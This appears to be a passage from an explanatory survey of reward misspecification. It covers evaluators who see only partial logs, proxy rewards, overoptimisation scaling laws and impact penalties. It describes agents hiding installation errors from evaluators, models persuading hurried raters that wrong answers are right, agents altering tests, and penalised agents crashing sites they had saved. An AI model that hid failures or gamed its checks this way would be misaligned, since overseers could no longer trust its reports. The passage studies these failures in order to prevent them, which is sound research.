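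In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then choose to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can discard any error message by adding a few characters to the command, but hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

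Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure makes it look 2 points better. The table gives average returns for this case and for a case where success is rare and the evaluator is suspicious.

| Policy | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent return |
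|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. More suspicion would fix this, and with these rewards the agent switches to logging once the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6. The second case leads to overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but a silent log now looks so bad to the evaluator that the agent attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

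A second example shows that there may be no right amount of trust to place in a silent log. The agent can install another package, NumPy, in a quiet mode that logs only errors, or in a verbose mode that fills the log with text the user doesn't want. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for clutter, the quiet installation has the highest true return, at 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose one and 1 for skipping NumPy. But skipping NumPy always produces a silent log, while the quiet installation does so only half the time. The other half, it logs an error, which the evaluator scores at 0 in total. The quiet installation therefore looks half as good as doing nothing, however much the evaluator trusts a silent log. The agent learns to skip the installation if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, and to use verbose mode if the evaluator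 puts that chance below 30%.

These examples are tiny, and the theorem assumes unlimited data and a fixed belief that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to do. An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly even with no observations. Real evaluators fall far short of this, and there is evidence that the first failure happens. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. The paper also cites work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training on human feedback taught language models to convince hurried evaluators that wrong answers and faulty programs were right.

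### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If the learner knew what the evaluator believed, it could attribute each judgement to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred instead of the actual behaviour. Lang and colleagues show that the evaluator's choices would then determine **B**G up to a constant, where G is the return function and **B** is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each history. G and G + G′ therefore fit the choices equally well whenever **B**G′ = 0 and some reward function could produce G′.

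This ambiguity can do more damage than the uncertainty about potentials that remains when evaluators see everything, because it can change which policy is best. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two settings are equally likely, a learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. Both are actually worth 10, but the evaluator would make the same choices if a success with logging on were worth 0 and a success with errors hidden were worth 20. With those values, hiding errors has an average return of 8 in the 50% case, compared with −1.5 for logging them. A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly could therefore still train an agent to hide its errors.

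No ambiguity remains in the NumPy example. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, two for each package, and standard learning led to the wrong policy in all four. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory had predicted that the data would leave that case ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return.

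The larger obstacle is **B** itself. Nobody reading a log forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore replace histories with features, the high-level things a person cares about. For a piece of code these might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. Let λ(*h*) list how strongly each feature is really present in history *h*, ε(*o*) list how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after seeing *o*, and R give the value of each feature. Then

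- true return: G(*h*) = λ(*h*) · R
- the evaluator's score: G_O(*o*) = ε(*o*) · R

Suppose a reviewer scores several blocks of code. Only one has a vulnerability, and the reviewer misses it and gives the block 4 points because the code is valid. The scores then contain no evidence of how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data as well as one that penalizes them.

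If the reviewer notices a vulnerability in a second valid block and scores that block −6, a learner given what the reviewer noticed can infer that validity is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10, and can correct the first block's score from 4 to −6. A learner that models the reviewer as noticing everything has two blocks with the same contents but different scores. If it fits their average, −1, it will assign a vulnerability −5, half the reviewer's penalty.

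Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if its data determine the return function. They prove that a model is complete whenever the true features λ(*h*) of every possible history are a weighted sum of feature lists ε(*o*) that the evaluator has believed. The evaluator can make many mistakes, provided that they recognise each important feature in some case and the learner knows which cases those are.

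A developer won't usually have a list of the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré prove that a different set can replace them if a single linear map Ψ translates it into the evaluator's:

Ψλ̂(*h*) = λ(*h*) and Ψε̂(*o*) = ε(*o*)

Here λ̂ is the substitute list of what happened, and ε̂ is the substitute list of what the evaluator believes happened. The paper makes a preliminary proposal to take both from adapted foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots. It describes sparse autoencoders as encouraging, because they linearly convert a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. The paper is theoretical, so it is an open question whether a real network's features would satisfy these equations.

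Linearity is a strong requirement for the map. Suppose a network has one feature for "puts the user's text into a database query" and another for "does not check the user's text", and code is vulnerable only if it does both. A linear map that assigns zero vulnerability to each feature alone also assigns zero to the two together. The network therefore needs a separate feature for this combination and for every other combination that matters to the reviewer.

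A richer set of features also leaves more to learn. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person watches a robot hand and a button from one side and can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. A reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image cancels out in everything the person sees, so the data can't rule out that reward. The ambiguity disappears once the designer assumes that mirror images have the same value, as the person's concepts already imply. A designer who uses a network's concepts has to supply such assumptions separately.

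The two lists λ̂ and ε̂ correspond closely to ARC's two reporters, since λ̂ has to describe what happened and ε̂ what a person would believe. Lang and Forré's method requires both, and the network must keep them distinct when the reviewer is mistaken. If a developer fits λ̂ to labels from the same reviewer, λ̂ may match ε̂, in which case the learned return will again be G_obs.

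## Which choices hold up under strong optimisation

A reward that matches what a reviewer believed may do little harm while an agent behaves much like the agents the reviewer watched. It can do far more harm once the agent searches widely for whatever scores best, because the search also finds cases where the score is wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The harm depends largely on what kind of mistake the designer made.

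### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a reward based on only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing all of them forever.

Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Suppose the coding agent runs an online shop's server and divides 10 units of computing power between page speed, which gets *x*, and security scans, which get *y*. The owner's utility is

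U = log₂ *x* + log₂ *y*

so halving either amount loses 1 point. The agent's reward is just *x*.

| Power for speed (the reward) | Power for scans | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −6.64 |

The reward rises with every row, and at first the owner benefits. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by 1%, but the owner loses more than the agent had ever gained for them.

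Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its minimum. If any of a missing attribute were left, the robot could trade a little more of it for an attribute the reward includes. Any fixed reward that leaves out an attribute eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, whatever route the robot takes, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level the person might name. Second, the missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

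The shop meets both conditions, but small changes to it would break them. If the owner's utility were *x* + *y*, every split would give the owner a utility of 10 and the agent's reward would do no harm. If the operating system reserved 1 unit for scans, the agent would have to stop at the third row, where the owner is as well off as at the start.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify when the losses begin. The owner is better off than at the start for any *x* between 1 and 9, so a weak agent, or one stopped in time, would look like a success. The result also assumes that improving what the reward includes eventually uses up something it leaves out. That seems reasonable for computing power, money or people's attention, but less so for a small repair that doesn't affect the rest of the system.

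### When improving a proxy can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward, meaning a reward that stands in for the one the designer really has in mind. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂ its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

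J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, improving the proxy can never make the true return worse.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

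That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A robot that never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time has 0.6 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true return is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. An expected return is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Since probabilities can change by any amount, an agent can always do slightly more of one thing and slightly less of another. If two reward functions differ even a little in which of these changes they favour, some change will raise one return and lower the other. When all policies are available, an unhackable pair must therefore rank every policy identically, unless one of the reward functions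 gives all policies the same return. A designer with a proxy that ranked every policy correctly would not need a separate "true" reward.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. Both sets still allow small changes of probability in every direction, and the proof requires only that. But useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, as in the cleaning example.

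The theorem gives limited cause for alarm because its definition counts any loss, however small, and includes policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy.

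Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more forgiving standard. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward while the agent follows that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy of the shop's agent gives 1 unit to speed, the agent is hacking by this standard only after *x* passes 9. By the stricter definition, the reward is already hackable because the owner's utility falls when *x* goes from 5 to 6.

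### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often flawed rewards do harm in practice. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They then trained agents on each, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and measured how well the agents did on the intended reward.

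| Error in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of average journey time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Speed and journey time can favour different behaviour, even though they sound like two ways to measure the same thing. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that nobody else had to slow down.

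A made-up example shows why this scored well. If the car merges and all 21 cars travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops while the other 20 travel at 30, the average is about 28.6. But over 3 kilometres, every journey takes 120 seconds if the car merges, while the average journey takes about 186 seconds if the car stops and waits half an hour before it can leave.

Nine rewards are too few to establish that wrong weights are the safest kind of error, but the shop example suggests why they might be. If its agent maximised 3 log₂ *x* + log₂ *y*, giving speed three times its proper weight, it would choose 7.5 units for speed and 2.5 for scans. The owner's utility would be 4.23, not far below the best possible 4.64. The agent gives up only part of an attribute that has too little weight. This depends on the logarithms, because an agent that maximised 3*x* + *y* would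 put all its power into speed.

Larger networks generally earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one, and in four cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of these drops. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. A game reward that put too little weight on smooth movement also did harm when training went on long enough, although it is not among the five failures in the table.

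These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents were small and worked in narrow simulations. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than earlier public models is consistent with their results. But METR compared finished models that differ in many ways, so its result can't separate the effects of capability and training.

### Overoptimisation curves

The standard early measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

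They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the result had moved from the original policy π₀ by

d = √D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models. For best-of-*n*, D is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, starting from 0, followed these curves:

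- best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data and differ between the two methods. In each formula, the α term describes the initial gain and the β term describes the growing loss.

The best place to stop is where the slope of the gold score is zero, which for best-of-*n* is d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The score falls back to 0 at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers, so best-of-*n* rarely gets there. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy where the last one ended. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

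Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more, which seems to conflict with the traffic experiments. When they optimised a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. However, they compared only two sizes, and writing an answer may offer fewer opportunities for a new kind of trick than driving.

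Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The expected gold score is then half the proxy score, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores still improves the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy suggests. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must behave differently at the extremes, for example by becoming larger among unusual answers.

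The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some developers train the language model directly on people's choices, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too. They measured quality using GPT-4's preferences between answers.

### How far the data will stretch

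Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. They treat the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons, a fraction *p* of answers is relevant to any given request, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the original, the average gain is at most

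σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

The best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly σ√(2 ln N). M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answers, so the best the agent can do is choose the best relevant answer among those 2M.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. With larger proxies and error-free choices, √(ln M) fit better than ln M.

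In either case, extra data help little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by about 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow in line with ln(*p*M). With M at 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.01, K is about 8, and ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3. A developer can't easily apply this rule, because *p* is a stylised quantity with no obvious way to measure it, and the researchers found the best stopping point in their experiments by looking at gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. The theory also doesn't predict the decline. Its ideal proxy gives answers outside the data an average score, so exceeding the budget neither helps nor harms. But a neural network generalises to those answers and can be badly wrong about them.

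### An information bound for objectives based on outcomes

The experiments so far involve limited agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead considers an agent that knows how its environment works and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, but its reward can't depend on how the agent brought it about.

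They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any information is usually harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. A capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two baselines. They prove that if a proxy r̂ keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold, the information it contains about the true reward r* satisfies

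I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(Bernoulli(V) ‖ Bernoulli(b))

Here *p* is the best expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the chance that a fully capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the ways the environment might turn out to work. The term b is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half the standard deviation. Bernoulli(V) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability V, so the divergence is

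V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, this comes to 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Divide the possible outcomes into a million groups, and suppose only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy's top-ranked outcome within each group should be safe for as many groups as possible. If 1% of outcomes are safe, raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes about 2.33 bits of information per group, and the designer has to provide them for all million groups.

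Yet 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. A comparison between two histories provides at most 1 bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about three times the number of labels OpenAI collected for its 2023 mathematics experiment. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. The case for catastrophe depends on much smaller values of *p* or *b*.

| *p* | b | Least information needed | As a file |
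|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 million bits | 21 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 trillion bits | 21 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. These figures are guesses. With V at 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Because b includes half a standard deviation, a value that small would mean that maximising an arbitrary reward almost always produces a true reward of almost exactly zero.

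The bound also covers information from any source. A reward model built on a language model may have learned a lot about what people want from its training text, before anyone labelled a comparison. The designer therefore doesn't have to supply every bit by hand, though nobody knows how much of that information would remain in the proxy.

### Does learning about one outcome help with others?

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's values are correlated across outcomes. If leaking passwords is bad in one history, it is very probably bad in another. If the true reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, ten 32-bit weights, or 320 bits in all, would specify it for every outcome, however small *p* was. But a designer who missed an eleventh feature would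 still face Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's problem.

Marklund and colleagues treat independence as a limitation and prove a second theorem that relaxes it. They divide the outcomes into independent cells, and all outcomes in a cell have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the expected attainability of a whole cell.

They argue that this hardly helps. If every action has a definite result, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But the argument depends on the second condition. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes and each is attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about one in 1,000, so the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300.

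With broad cells, the bound can be very small. If all histories in which the program works and nobody loses data are equally good, a capable agent can nearly always reach one of them, so *p* is close to 1 and the theorem requires only 2 or 3 bits. The bound therefore depends mainly on how finely one must divide outcomes before everything in a cell is equally good. The theorem does not determine this, and it depends on having concepts that match what people care about.

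The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can reach. Locks, laws and backups exist partly to make bad outcomes hard to reach. Where they work, the theorem doesn't apply and less information may be enough, although a very capable agent might get around them.

The theorem applies only to fixed rewards for outcomes, so it doesn't cover an agent that imitates people or, as in MONA, acts on an overseer's approval. It also concerns agents that actually maximise their reward. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training a model before deploying it, and the paper leaves open when such a model would behave like a maximiser.

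### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The most common remedy is to limit how far training can move a policy from a base policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limit on optimisation give better results than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It does not show how to find a good limit for the proxy a developer has.

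Developers usually reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A limit on KL divergence also permits some very harmful changes. Suppose a base policy alters the tests in one run out of 1,000. A policy that always alters them, but otherwise behaves as the base policy does in those runs, has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is within the budget of 8 calculated above. Because the divergence measures how unusual a change in behaviour is rather than how much damage it does, one decisive act in a long task can add little to the divergence.

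Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit in 2016, called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy score and chooses at random from, say, the top 1%. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the probability of altering the tests would be at most 10%. The protection is only as good as the base policy, and a quantilizer will seldom find a brilliant plan that the base policy almost never produces.

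Other work tries to improve the proxy while keeping the base policy as the standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward and proves that the best policy under the repaired reward is no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is good, but it doesn't ensure any improvement.

### Changing the reward along the way

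A designer can also update the reward as the agent works. In the shop example, the owner would reward speed until both uses had 5 units, then stop the agent. An owner who checked a little late and found 7 units for speed would still have a utility of 4.39. One who returned after the agent had finished could find almost no scans.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating a robot's reward can guarantee improvement. At each check, the person rewards the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

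Marklund and colleagues also favour continued learning, in which the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer can then wait to see which environment they are in, instead of specifying a safe choice for every possible one. However, the person has to notice when something the reward doesn't mention is getting worse. A shop owner who never sees the scan reports won't know when to change the reward. The agent must also be unable to steer the updates, which is hard to ensure when people can change the learning process as it runs.

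### Measuring change from a baseline

A designer can add a second quantity that penalises the agent for changing the world, instead of listing everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and the reward values the others correctly given those levels, each gain in reward is a real gain. In the shop, though, all 10 units are in use, so an agent that keeps scans at 9 can't improve speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also think it is difficult to make an agent preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

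Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of change. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. If R(*s*, *x*) is how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, the penalty in state *s* is the average over all states *x* of

max(0, R(baseline, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*))

Suppose there are only two states, one with a folder and one without it. The agent can reach both before deletion, but only the one without the folder after permanent deletion, so the penalty is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the agent archives the folder instead, it can still reach both states and there is no penalty.

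Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related measure in 2019, attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalises the average change, whether gain or loss, in how well the agent could achieve them. If the agent could score 3 and 5 on two such goals, and administrator rights would let it score 9 on each, the penalty for acquiring those rights is (6 + 4)/2, or 5. Relative reachability would not penalise this, since no state becomes harder to reach. The newer measure therefore also discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need.

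Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse what the agent does. Three situations on the shop's server illustrate this, with the agent penalised for any difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Customers place new orders | The agent has just prevented a crash | The agent has taken the site offline for a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Reason to block the orders | No reason to cause the crash | Reason to put the site back online |
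| The world if the agent had never acted | No reason to interfere | Reason to cause the crash after all | Reason to put the site back online |
| The world if the agent does nothing at this step | No reason to interfere | No reason to cause the crash | No reason to put the site back online |

With the first baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. The second baseline avoids this but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. After the agent collects the reward for preventing the crash, it can make the world more like the one in which it never acted by crashing the site itself. Relative reachability weakens this incentive because it counts only lost options, and a working site can still crash later.

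The third baseline removes both problems by starting afresh at each step. But it also removes the agent's reason to clean up after itself, so the designer must make restoring the site part of the task. This baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a deletion for next week, the deletion will happen whether or not the agent acts tomorrow, so tomorrow's comparison won't count it. To count it, the designer has to compare predicted futures when the agent schedules the deletion.

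Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in 2020 in SafeLife, a game with large worlds of changing patterns. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still doing its tasks. This is encouraging because the designers didn't have to list the side effects. A coding agent connected to the internet would be a harder case, because it would have to predict how its actions affect many other people and programs. The measure would also have to give a lost photo more weight than a rewritten log file, which a plain average over states does not do.
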